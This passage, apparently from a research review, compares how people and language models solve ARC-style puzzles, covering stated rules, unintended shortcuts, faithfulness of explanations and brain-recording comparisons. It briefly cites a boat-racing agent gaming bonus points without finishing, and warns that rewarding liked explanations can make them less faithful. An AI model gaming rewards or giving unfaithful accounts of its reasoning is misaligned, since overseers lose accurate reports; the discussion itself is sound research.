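Token counts also have no common unit across models. On the ARCANA tasks, Chen and colleagues recorded an average of 169,000 tokens per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.46 million for Grok 4.1 Fast, including failed attempts. These figures don't show that Grok deliberated 15 times as long. Researchers can compare which tasks make each model write more, but they can't meaningfully compare totals between models.

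People's solving times and models' token counts can also diverge when a solver is stuck. A person may give up and submit a guess after a minute, while a model may keep trying ideas until it reaches its limit. The failed task would then be quick for the person and long for the model, even though it was hard for both. Researchers should therefore compare successful and failed attempts separately.

### Edits and written reasoning

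Models have no obvious equivalent to a person's edits. A model usually writes its answer once, row by row, because that is how it produces text, so the order doesn't show which shapes it thought of first. Its written reasoning may contain drafts of the grid, which researchers could compare with the intermediate grids in human logs. But a model may also describe a change in words without drawing it, and a person may imagine several drafts before touching the mouse. The written reasoning also may not reflect how the model found its answer.

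If a model used the same editor as people to fill in cells, copy shapes and undo mistakes, its edits would be recorded in the same format, and researchers could calculate the Jaccard similarity between its edits and a person's. They would have to compare this with the similarity between two people who submitted the same grid, since the answer itself determines many of the edits. The model might still work out the whole answer first and then enter it from top to bottom, and its edits would then show only how it uses the editor.

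Researchers could get more comparable steps by showing people and models one demonstration at a time and asking for an answer after each. On the task with the red shape, a solver who picks the rightmost shape after two demonstrations should change the answer after the third. Researchers could then use the answers, rather than clicks or tokens, to see when each solver gave up a wrong rule and what replaced it.

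The order of the demonstrations could matter too. On H-ARC's training tasks, of people's wrong rules that fitted only some of the demonstrations, 41% fitted the first one or more on the screen, compared with 17% for the last. On the evaluation tasks, the figures were 30% and 16%. People may test a rule on the first few demonstrations and then stop checking. Or, as LeGris and colleagues point out, task designers may put the simplest demonstrations first. Of the models, only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort showed a similar pattern. Shuffling the demonstrations would separate the two explanations, because people who check from the top would still favour whichever ones came first.

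## Comparing the rules that people and models state

Researchers can infer which rule a solver used from edits, token counts and finished grids, or they can ask the solver to state it. Beger and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) had three reasoning models state a rule with every answer, and compared these rules with ones that people had written for the same puzzles. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether people and models solve ARC-style tasks with the same ideas.

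### ConceptARC and the early human lead

The puzzles came from ConceptARC. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) argued that solving one ARC task is weak evidence that a solver understands the concept behind it, because a narrower trick may work on that task. They therefore designed ten tasks around each of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "count". Each task has three test grids, for a total of 480.

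Tasks about the same concept can look very different. In one task about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape. In another, the solver keeps the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical but only the left half if they are not. A trick that works on one task is unlikely to work on the others.

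Moskvichev and colleagues made the tasks easier than Chollet's. People solved 91% of the items within three attempts, while GPT-4 solved between 19% and 25%, depending on its settings. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, raised GPT-4's score to 33% by giving it fuller instructions and a solved example. They also gave GPT-4V 48 even simpler tasks as images. GPT-4V solved at most 25%, compared with 69% for GPT-4 reading text and 95% for people.

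GPT-4V sometimes described the right grid after stating a wrong rule, and sometimes did the reverse. Mitchell and colleagues scored only the grids, as nearly all ARC studies have done.

### Why people score 91% in one paper and 73% in another

Moskvichev and colleagues reported human accuracy of 91% overall and above 90% on 11 of the 16 concepts. Beger and colleagues used data from the same experiment but reported 73% overall. The overall figures differ mainly because the first is based on three attempts and the second on one. Two extra attempts raised accuracy by 16 points on H-ARC's training tasks, so a gain of 18 points is plausible.

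Excluding participants can't explain the gap. Moskvichev and colleagues removed 67 of their 482 participants, 55 for writing empty or meaningless explanations and 12 for failing at least two of three very easy check tasks. If all 67 had stayed in and solved nothing, human accuracy would have dropped only from 91% to about 78%.

The method of averaging makes little difference either. Moskvichev and colleagues calculated the share of people who solved each test item and then averaged those shares over the 30 items for each concept. Averaging the one-attempt scores for the 16 concepts gives 73% or 74%, depending on which of two slightly different published tables we use.

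The 73% is the right figure to compare with models that also had one attempt. But the exclusions still matter when comparing rules. If Beger and colleagues kept the exclusions, their human sample left out the people who gave the worst explanations, while no model was removed for that reason.

### Accuracy with text and with images

Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received the grids as digits or images, and in some runs they could write and run Python code. The table shows accuracy at medium reasoning effort.

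| Solver | Text | Text with tools | Images | Images with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| People | – | – | 73% | – |

With text, o3 did slightly better than people. With images, all three models failed almost completely without tools. Only o3 improved much when given tools, and it often used computer-vision software to read the picture.

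Some of the failures had little to do with reasoning. Claude often wrote its grid in the wrong format, and accepting those grids would raise its text score from 60.2% to 72.5%. The size of the answer also seems to matter. On "clean up" tasks, where the solver removes stray cells and reproduces the rest, o3 scored 47% with text and tools, while people scored 89%. On "count" tasks, which often need only a short row of cells, o3 scored 80% and people 61%. People could start from a copy of the test grid, so a large answer took them less work.

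### Four rules for one task

Beger and colleagues classed a stated rule as incorrect if it failed on any demonstration. They classed rules that fit every demonstration as either intended or unintended.

In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. One person and Claude both gave the intended rule. The person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only," and Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions and keep those in between.

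Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code, and remove the first two. This rule counted as unintended rather than incorrect because it fitted every demonstration, although it gave the wrong answer for the test grid. o3's rule was to remove every shape of the smallest size, which counted as incorrect because it failed on the demonstrations.

Three invented grids show how these rules come apart. Each grid has three shapes, one above another.

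| Cells in the top, middle and bottom shapes | Remove top and bottom | Remove the two smallest | Remove all of the smallest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 2 | Top and bottom | Top and bottom | Top and bottom |
| 2, 6, 4 | Top and bottom | Top and bottom | Top only |
| 6, 2, 4 | Top and bottom | Middle and bottom | Middle only |

If the first two grids are the demonstrations, they contradict o3's rule but fit Gemini's. Only the third grid distinguishes Gemini's rule from the intended one. Beger and colleagues stress that they do not consider unintended rules mistakes. Gemini found a real regularity, though not the one a person would be likely to notice.

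Some unintended rules still produce the right answer on the test grid. In one task with overlapping shapes, the solver had to find the shape at the bottom of the pile. Claude instead looked for the colour with the lowest density, meaning the fewest cells relative to the size of the box around them. This rule gives the right answer on all three of the task's test grids, so accuracy alone could not have revealed it.

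Other cases are less clear. For a task about inside and outside, Gemini's stated rule treated black cells as outside if they were connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues classed this as unintended because it traces paths between cells instead of using containment. But "connected to the edge" is a reasonable definition of "outside", and another rater might see the rule as a more exact statement of the intended concept.

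To check how far such judgements varied, four raters independently classified 192 rules. Pairs of raters agreed on an average of 84.8% of the rules, with a kappa of 0.70. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about half the rules by chance. This is good agreement for such a subjective task, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all the raters shared. Hiding the source of each rule would not have done much to prevent such a bias, because rules about "values" and "indices" are easy to recognise as a model's.

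### Correct answers and the rules behind them

The next table covers correct answers only. The models had text input, medium effort and tools.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

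o3 stated an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct answers, compared with about 7% for people. Unintended rules account for most of the difference. Beger and colleagues concluded that accuracy on tasks presented as text can substantially overestimate a model's ability to reason with humanlike abstractions.

The 7% figure for people depends on how we treat the rules that raters could not classify, which were almost a fifth of the rules people gave for correct answers. Some were missing or did not address the task, and others were too unclear to judge. If we leave them out, the figure rises to 9%. If all of them came from people who had an unintended or incorrect rule in mind, it would be 26%, about the same as for o3. That is very unlikely, since people who wrote clearly rarely had such rules. But people would match Claude if this were true of only about 60% of the unclassified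 rules, so the evidence that people differ from Claude is weaker than the evidence that they differ from o3.

Models relied on unintended rules most often in tasks about overlapping shapes and in "clean up" tasks. When these tasks were presented as text, unintended rules made up 71% and 52%, respectively, of the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations. People looking at a picture see at once that one shape lies on top of another. In rows of digits, the covered shape appears as a broken pattern of numbers, and few of the models' rules mentioned depth.

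Beger and colleagues also compared the wording of the rules given with correct answers. People more often used words for objects, such as "shape" and "line", while models more often used words for parts of a grid, such as "cell" and "row". This fits the other results, but the researchers chose the word lists after reading the rules and call the analysis preliminary. The instructions could also have affected the wording. The models had to state a transformation rule, whereas people described their solutions in a study that aimed to collect instructions another person could follow.

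### The right rule with the wrong grid

A solver can also find the intended rule and still draw the wrong grid. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) argues that accuracy mixes together finding a rule, applying it and remembering it from training. Beger and colleagues published a breakdown that separates the first two. The table covers all 480 items at medium effort with tools, whether or not the grid was correct.

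| Model and input | Correct grid | Intended rule | Any rule that fits the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46% | 68% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% | 29% |

When given images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. o3 stated the rule 40.0% of the time and produced the correct grid 29.2% of the time. Accuracy therefore underestimated how often the models had found the intended rule. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) had reported the same pattern on a small scale. GPT-4V described the correct grid for two of 50 ARC tasks and had the right logic but the wrong grid for three more.

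The models often failed because they misread the picture. Beger and colleagues found visual errors, such as wrong grid dimensions or slightly misplaced objects, in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Without tools, o3 solved only 5.6% of the image items but stated the intended rule on about 30%. Tools raised its accuracy by 24 points but raised how often it stated the intended rule by only about 10, which suggests that they helped it more with reading and drawing grids than with finding rules.

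In the text results, o3 was about 20 points more accurate than Claude, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often. Much of o3's lead came from unintended rules that happened to give the right answer. Claude's accuracy did not overestimate how often it found the intended rule.

o3 found some rule that fitted every demonstration on about 86% of the items. Even among its wrong answers, 52% came with an unintended rule of this kind. Someone who wants to know whether o3 can find patterns should be more impressed by these results than its accuracy would suggest. Someone who wants to know whether it finds the patterns people find should be less impressed.

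We can't fill in the same row for people, because Moskvichev and colleagues asked for a rule only after a correct answer. People gave a correct grid on 73% of first attempts, and 74% of the rules they stated for correct answers were the intended ones, so they had the intended rule on at least 54% of items. That is slightly below o3's 57%. The true figure is probably much higher, because it would include people who understood the rule but described it unclearly and people who knew the rule but made a mistake in the grid. Moskvichev and colleagues saw many such mistakes, including one by a person who correctly copied an object into a rectangle but then deleted the original.

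LeGris and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the rules behind people's wrong answers to ARC tasks. They reconstructed these rules and found that only 1.7% of the wrong answers they could reproduce matched a rule that fitted every demonstration. This is far below o3's 52% and suggests that people who answer incorrectly have usually not found a valid alternative rule. However, the tasks were different, and the reconstruction started from the correct program, so it would probably have missed rules very different from the intended one, such as sorting shapes by colour code.

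### Would people use the same shortcuts if they read digits?

People saw coloured pictures, while the models whose rules looked least human received the grids as integers. A person given rows of digits might also notice that the second-smallest number always gives the right answer. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this, but reply that it does not affect their argument. Other researchers had taken high scores on these digit grids as a sign of humanlike abstraction, and the stated rules show that this inference is unsafe.

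The reply counts against the inference that models are less inclined than people to use the intended abstractions when both have the same input, although the study's comparison of 27% with 7% can easily give that impression.

When o3 worked from images with tools, it stated an unintended or incorrect rule for 30% of its correct answers, about the same share as with text. This suggests that digits are not the whole explanation. But o3 could have used its tools to turn the pictures into numbers, and a solver that misreads a picture can state a strange rule even if it is looking for the right kind of pattern.

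In another experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit in the public evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark and so on. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice with the digits and twice with the symbols. Its average score fell from 79% with digits to 65% with symbols on ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

They inferred that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the digits, so that training on ARC tasks had made it too dependent on the usual code. The drop is large enough to show that the choice of code matters, but it may also have a simpler cause. A model trained on far more grids of digits than of punctuation could track the symbols less accurately, even if it never does arithmetic on the colours. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would keep the characters familiar and test the ARC colour code more directly.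 GPT-5.2 also kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score when symbols replaced the digits, so most of its correct answers there can't have depended on numerical shortcuts.

### Does the stated rule explain the answer?

A stated rule is faithful if it describes how the solver reached its answer. A model could reach its answer in one way and then state a different rule. The models gave the rule as part of their final answer, after private reasoning that Beger and colleagues did not analyse.

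The researchers judged whether each stated rule matched the grid that came with it. After they excluded missing or badly formatted grids and unclear rules, 92% to 98% of the rules matched, depending on the model and the type of input. They concluded that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning.

A stated rule must match the grid to be faithful, but a match isn't enough, because a correct grid fits the intended rule and many unintended ones equally well. On the first two invented grids above, a model could remove the two smallest shapes and state that it had removed the top and bottom ones, and nobody could tell. Wrong grids are better evidence, because if a model states an odd rule and its grid contains exactly the mistake that rule would produce, the rule probably played some part in the answer.

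Researchers could check this more strictly with new test grids on which the stated and intended rules lead to different answers. For Claude's density rule, they could put a dense shape at the bottom of the pile. If Claude then chose a sparser shape higher up, it was probably using density. If it still chose the bottom shape, its stated rule was a poor description of what it did.

People's rules raise the same problem. People wrote them after learning that their answer was correct, and may have turned a vague impression into a clear instruction. A written rule can still be useful even if it doesn't record how the person reasoned. Moskvichev and colleagues report that Acquaviva and colleagues found people could solve a task from another person's instructions about 88% of the time. Giving people the models' rules in the same way would show whether those rules are usable, and would depend less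 on the judgement of a few raters.

### The same model can state different rules

Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 items, using text without tools. The overall results were stable, but answers to individual items varied between runs. All three runs received the same rule label on only 54% to 56% of the items, depending on the model, and any two runs agreed on 66% to 71%. Inconsistent labelling could account for some of this variation, but the four raters had agreed more often than that, so the rules probably changed too.

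One answer is therefore not enough to conclude that o3 "solves this task by" sorting numbers. The unintended rule may be one of several that the model finds in different runs. Across all its text runs in the main experiment, which varied in effort and tools, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the items. The three models together did so for 95%, and people did so for 99%. Like ARC Prize's panel scores, these figures measure what solvers can do, not what they usually do. By that standard, the models could find the intended abstractions on nearly every task.

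### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated this hand-coding of rules with models from 2026. Beger and colleagues reply that their argument about performance and competence also applies to newer models. They are right about the argument, but the 27% figure does not apply to those models, since stronger models may state the intended rule more often or may have become better at finding shortcuts.

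Accuracy on ConceptARC has risen. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, the open model Qwen3.5-27B solved 86.7% of the original items with one attempt each, compared with 73% for people. Because those tasks have been public since 2023, the researchers also generated 1,600 new ones on the same 16 concepts. They judged the new tasks to be no harder than the originals, but the model's accuracy fell to 63.5%. Exposure to the old tasks could explain part of the drop. The new tasks also differ in design, especially those about counting, where accuracy fell from 91% to 33%.

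Each new task has ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid on 93% of the tasks but all ten on only 23%. A model using an unintended rule that works on some grids would produce this pattern, but so would a model that knows the intended rule and sometimes makes mistakes applying it. If the second model had a 95% chance of drawing each grid correctly, it would get all ten right only 60% of the time. The researchers did not collect stated rules, which might have distinguished the two explanations.

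The researchers looked instead at the models' internal activity after the last demonstration. In Qwen3.5-27B, tasks that shared an action, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar patterns of activity than tasks that shared a concept, such as inside and outside. This suggests that the model represents something more general than the details of each grid, although the researchers have not shown that it uses these patterns to find its answers. We also don't know whether people would group the tasks by concept. A person asked to pick the right concept from a list did so for 97% of the tasks, but might have sorted them by action if free to choose how to group them.

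In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether models can use a rule as well as state it. They gave five newer models the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and had them use each rule in five ways: write it as a program, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

| Model | Standard ARC answer | Correct program | All five uses | Wrong judgements after a correct program |
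|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 46.6% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 58.2% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 37.6% | 6.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 38.6% | 7.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 20.6% | 16.6% |

The scores for all five uses are low partly because one failure fails the whole task. The researchers put more weight on the finding that when a model wrote a correct program but wrongly answered one of the other questions, the program agreed with that answer only 21.1% of the time. They took this as direct evidence that models frequently contradict rules they have stated correctly.

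That figure is less informative than it looks, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. A more useful measure is how often a model answers wrongly after writing a correct program. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives this rate for individual judgements about pairs of grids. The three leading companies' models were wrong in about 3% to 7% of these judgements, and in 7% to 18% of cases where they had to invent a new pair.

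Each question also began a new session, so the model could not see the program it had written and had to work out the rule again. A wrong answer may mean it found a different rule the second time, as the models often did on ConceptARC. To test whether a model can follow its own rule, researchers would have to show it the program before asking the other questions. They would also need to give the five tests to people, since nobody has yet measured how often a person who states an ARC rule correctly then misapplies it.

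## What similar behaviour can show about reasoning

Researchers who find that a model answers ARC tasks as people do may conclude that it also reasons as people do. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. People and the model give similar answers to these tasks.
2. People reach their answers by a certain kind of reasoning, such as looking for a rule about objects.
3. A solver that reasoned in another way would probably not give such similar answers.
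4. Therefore, the model probably reasons as people do.

Accuracy is evidence only for the first premise, and it is weak evidence because two solvers with the same score may fail on different tasks. The second premise needs evidence about people, such as the rules they write down. The third needs evidence about the tasks, which is the easiest kind to overlook. Without it, the argument has the same flaw as concluding that an animal is a whale because it lives in the sea and whales live in the sea. Arguments from models to behaviour and brain data are common enough that the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest and a colleague have analysed them formally.

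In 2023, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a related criticism of research on neural networks that recognise objects as well as people do. According to *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), they found remarkably weak evidence that these networks recognise objects in the way people do, and called for severe testing. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. The third premise is in effect that ARC tasks are a severe test of shared reasoning.

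Ivanova (2023), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, describes a well-known test that turned out not to be severe. In one item, the model is given the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small" and must say what is too small. By 2020, language models answered more than 90% of such questions correctly. But when researchers deleted the two nouns, or the whole first half of the sentence, models still chose the right answer more often than chance. Some of their success must therefore have come from associations between words. A similar control for ARC would remove the demonstrations. A model that still drew the right grid would have to be remembering the task or guessing a common type of rule.

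### Ninety-five items and five

Suppose the intended rule for 100 items is "keep the tallest shape", but a model might be using the shortcut "keep the shape with the most cells". On 95 items, the tallest shape also has the most cells, so both rules give the same answer. On the other five, the tallest shape is thin and a shorter, wider one has more cells, so the rules give different answers.

| Solver | Correct on the 95 items | Correct on the 5 items | Score |
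|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the intended rule perfectly | 95 | 5 | 100% |
| Uses the shortcut perfectly | 95 | 0 | 95% |
| Uses the intended rule but slips on one item in ten | 85.5 on average | 4.5 on average | 90% |

The careless solver uses the intended rule but scores lower than the solver using the shortcut. Adding 900 more items on which the two rules agree would make the scores even more misleading, because the shortcut would then score 99.5%.

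The five items can be very informative. Suppose that on these items, a user of either rule gives that rule's answer 90% of the time and the other rule's answer 5% of the time. Each intended answer is then 18 times as likely to come from a user of the intended rule. If a model gives four intended answers and one shortcut answer, the evidence favours the intended rule by 18⁴ ÷ 18, or 5,832 to 1. A correct answer to any of the other 95 items is equally likely under both rules and doesn't change these odds. (The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model uses one rule throughout. The models that Beger and colleagues tested sometimes stated different rules in different runs.)

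The five items only help to rule out this shortcut, and another shortcut might agree with the intended rule on all 100 items. People need to take the five items too. If half of the people keep the shape with the most cells, a model that always keeps the tallest shape follows the intended rule but does not answer as people do.

Psychologists have found the same problem in their own experiments. Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an account of a 2025 lecture. In a 2007 study, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. Almost all of them later reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, but not after being pushed down.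 Babies who liked bouncing would therefore have made the same choice as babies who liked helpers. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the babies showed no preference.

In 2015, the original study's first author replied that the new scenes may have hidden the climber's goal from the babies. In 2024, a much larger study by 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell would like AI researchers to challenge each other's explanations in this way, which they rarely do.

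*Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers who test language models borrow methods from the study of animals. It cites a 1967 experiment in which chimpanzees had to pick the picture that matched a sample and came to be right more than 90% of the time. Further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate responses, one for each situation they had met, rather than learning to match.

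In a later experiment, pigeons memorised answers when there were only 24 pictures but switched to a general rule with larger sets of up to 768. If models behave similarly, training on a huge variety of ARC-style tasks could make them more likely to use general rules.

### Three senses of "the same way"

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed in 1982 that we can describe any information-processing system at three levels. The table shows these levels for an ARC-style task in which the solver must fill the answer grid with the more common of two colours.

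| Marr's level | What two solvers share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | The problem they solve | Both give the more common colour for every possible grid |
| Algorithmic | The procedure and the way they represent the grid | Both count the cells of each colour and compare the totals |
| Implementational | The physical mechanism | Both do this with brain cells |

Two solvers can give the same answers while using different procedures. If the task is to find which of two colours fills more cells in a grid, one solver might count the cells of each colour, while another crosses off one cell of each colour at a time until one colour runs out. Their answers would always agree, but their solving times might differ. A grid with 3 red cells and 20 blue ones and a grid with 10 red and 13 blue both take 23 counts, but the first takes 3 rounds of crossing off and the second takes 10. A solver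 that is much slower on the second grid probably isn't counting every cell.

Most of the unintended rules in the ConceptARC study differ from people's rules at the computational level, which means they produce different outputs on some grids. Researchers can detect the difference by testing those grids. A rotation and an equivalent pair of flips always produce the same output and differ only at the algorithmic level, so telling them apart requires evidence about the steps used to reach the answer.

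Whether people and models share reasoning is mainly a question about the algorithmic level. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers should set the physical mechanism aside, because a definition of reasoning that required brain cells would exclude computers regardless of any experimental result. Researchers still have to decide how closely two procedures must match. If one person counts cells by row and another by column, few of us would say that they reason differently. A reasonable standard is whether the model's procedure falls within the range of procedures that people use.

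### When failure misleads

A model can also fail a test despite having the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that failure always shows a lack of ability "auxiliary oversight". In one of their examples, researchers had found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

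The obstacle can also be inside the model. Millière and Rathkopf describe a small network that learned a form of addition in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock. It had developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with new sums. Its score on those sums improved once further training had removed the memorised answers. Anyone who looked only at the earlier score would have underestimated what the network had learned.

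A researcher could misuse these explanations by blaming any failure on perception, format or memory. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes or from other parts, but that is hard to tell from behaviour alone. A more practical test is whether performance recovers when researchers remove the supposed obstacle, as it did in Lampinen's experiment.

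It can also be unclear whether a model's error reflects a lack of the abilities ARC was meant to measure. Misjudging the width of a grid in an image is a problem separate from abstract reasoning. But a model that fails to see that one shape lies partly behind another may lack one of those abilities, since Chollet built ARC on core knowledge of objects.

Millière and Rathkopf's other form of anthropocentric bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that when a model succeeds with a strategy unlike people's, the strategy can't be general. Gemini's rule for the ConceptARC task about inside and outside may be a counterexample, and trying the rule on more complicated shapes would test this.

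### Real people as the standard

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, argues that critics often compare machines with an idealised person, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". Researchers showed the same bias in work on animals. In some studies, children sat on a familiar adult's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers through a plastic screen, and researchers then attributed the difference in results to intelligence.

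*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a similar double standard for errors. Researchers may dismiss people's mistakes as slips, but they count a model's mistakes as evidence that it lacks the ability. The equivalent in ARC research would be to judge a model's failures against a panel score instead of the average person's score.

Buckner also doubts that people know why they do things. In one type of experiment, people choose between two options and the experimenter secretly gives them the one they rejected. Most then readily explain why they "chose" it. The rules people write down for ARC tasks may also be partly reconstructed afterwards, though a rule is easier to check than a preference.

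People exploit loopholes too. OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game, and it learned to keep circling for bonus points without finishing the race. Buckner compares this with players of *Fallout 4* who spent 12 hours building and dismantling statues because each one earned a few experience points. We don't conclude that these players misunderstood the game. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a shortcut as proof that a model can't reason. But it doesn't show that people and models take the same shortcuts, and Buckner doesn't claim to have established a deep similarity between them.

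### Where the methodological advice conflicts

Ivanova recommends testing people and models under the same conditions by default, and clearly stating and justifying any differences. Rane and colleagues would instead "meet the organism where it is" and adapt the test so that the subject can engage with it. For ARC, the first approach favours giving models pictures, and the second favours giving them digits. Millière and Rathkopf want the incidental demands to be similar for people and models, which may require different formats. The choice of format again depends on whether researchers want to know what a model can do or whether it reasons as people do.

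Researchers also disagree about what to assume before they have the evidence. *Position* recommends Morgan's canon, a rule from animal psychology against explaining an action by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. Millière and Rathkopf object to correcting one bias with another and would rely on experiments alone. The canon is also hard to apply to a large model, because storing answers to millions of puzzles is not obviously simpler than learning one rule, whereas a learned association may be the simpler explanation for a pigeon's choice.

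Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, says it is unclear which abstractions underlie models' behaviour and recommends methods from developmental psychology. Babies and animals can't state a rule, so researchers have to infer it from their choices in carefully designed tasks. This avoids the problem of whether a stated rule is the one actually used. Mitchell, who helped collect the models' rules on ConceptARC, describes these stated rules as only a first approximation to the mechanism.

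Until researchers know how a model solves new ARC tasks, they could call its ability "functional abstraction", adapting a term from animal research. Adult meerkats give young pups injured prey to practise on, and biologists call this "functional teaching" because they don't know whether the adults understand what the pups have yet to learn.

### Is ability or similarity the right question?

Many people who use a model only want to know whether it can solve a new problem. For them, accuracy is enough if the tasks are new and varied enough to expose shortcuts. By that standard, the leading models' scores of more than 90% on ARC-AGI-2's hidden tasks are strong evidence that they can solve this type of puzzle, whatever method they use. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) go further and question the assumption that researchers should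 evaluate models on tests made for people.

Beger and colleagues accept that reasoning differently from humans is sometimes an advantage, for instance in finding patterns in protein sequences. But they argue that models must grasp human abstractions if they are to generalise and explain their reasoning in ways that people understand.

Generalisation is partly a matter of ability. If a model relies on a rule about colour codes that fails on new tasks, its accuracy on those tasks will fall, which can be seen without comparing it with people. If a model uses the same rules as people, they can also predict its answers more easily. Someone who has watched a model remove the top and bottom shapes from ten grids will expect it to do the same with the eleventh, and may be surprised if it was actually removing the two smallest shapes.

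Explanations are a stronger reason to care about similarity, because a rule about the second-smallest colour code is useless to someone who sees only colours. However, a model could learn to give human-sounding explanations without reasoning like a human. Buckner describes an experiment with a program that played the video game *Frogger*, in which people preferred explanations modelled on human players' comments over more accurate accounts of how the program had made its decisions. Developers who reward explanations that people like may therefore get less faithful ones.

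Whether to ask about ability or similarity depends on the purpose. A company that wants to automate a task needs to know whether a model can do it, while a psychologist who wants to use a model to study the human mind needs to know how similar it is to people. Buckner warns that arguments about "real" or "genuine" reasoning often seem to be about facts when they come from such differences of interest.

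### Changing a model's internal activity

Researchers can look inside a model for evidence that its answers don't provide. But finding a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept doesn't show that the model uses that pattern. Millière and Rathkopf caution that researchers can detect a feature in a large network even when it contributes little to what the network does.

An intervention is a better test. In activation patching, researchers record a model's internal activity on one task and copy part of it into a run on another. Suppose the demonstrations in the first task move a shape to the opposite corner, and those in the second recolour it. If the model then moves the shape in the second task, the copied activity probably carried the first task's rule. The patterns that *ConceptARC at Scale* found for actions such as moving and recolouring would be good candidates for this test.

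To test whether a model uses a humanlike rule, researchers would have to alter something more specific. In the overlapping-shapes task, they could change the model's internal activity that represents a shape's density without changing the shape's apparent depth. If the model then chose a different shape, this would be strong evidence that it had been using density.

Even a successful intervention may reveal only part of the method. Millière and Rathkopf cite work on small networks in which several procedures for the same sum ran at once and could interfere with each other. Outside researchers also can't intervene on commercial models whose internal workings are private. Partly for this reason, Ivanova recommends that basic research concentrate on open models, but closed models have the highest ARC scores.

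### Comparing models with brain recordings

An intervention on a model shows how the model solves a task, but not how a person does. Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) tried to compare the two directly in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition During Abstract Reasoning*. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 25 people completing sequences of icons. Each sequence followed a pattern such as ABBACDDC, where each letter stands for an icon, and people chose the missing last icon from four options. Eight open language models received the same sequences as words.

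People solved 82% of the items, and the three largest models solved between 75% and 82%. The researchers also checked whether people and models had difficulty with the same patterns. The correlation was 0.71 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.70 for a version of Llama trained to reason step by step, but only 0.27 for the ordinary Llama. Pinier and colleagues suggest that training in step-by-step reasoning might make errors more humanlike. But with only eight patterns, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0 to 0.94, so the difference between the two Llama models could easily be due to chance.

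Brain signals and a model's activity have no common unit, so the researchers compared them indirectly. They measured how much brain activity differed between each pair of the eight patterns, which gave 28 values. They did the same for each model and correlated its values with those from the brain. The brain signals came from the front of the head and were averaged over the moments when people's eyes settled on an icon.

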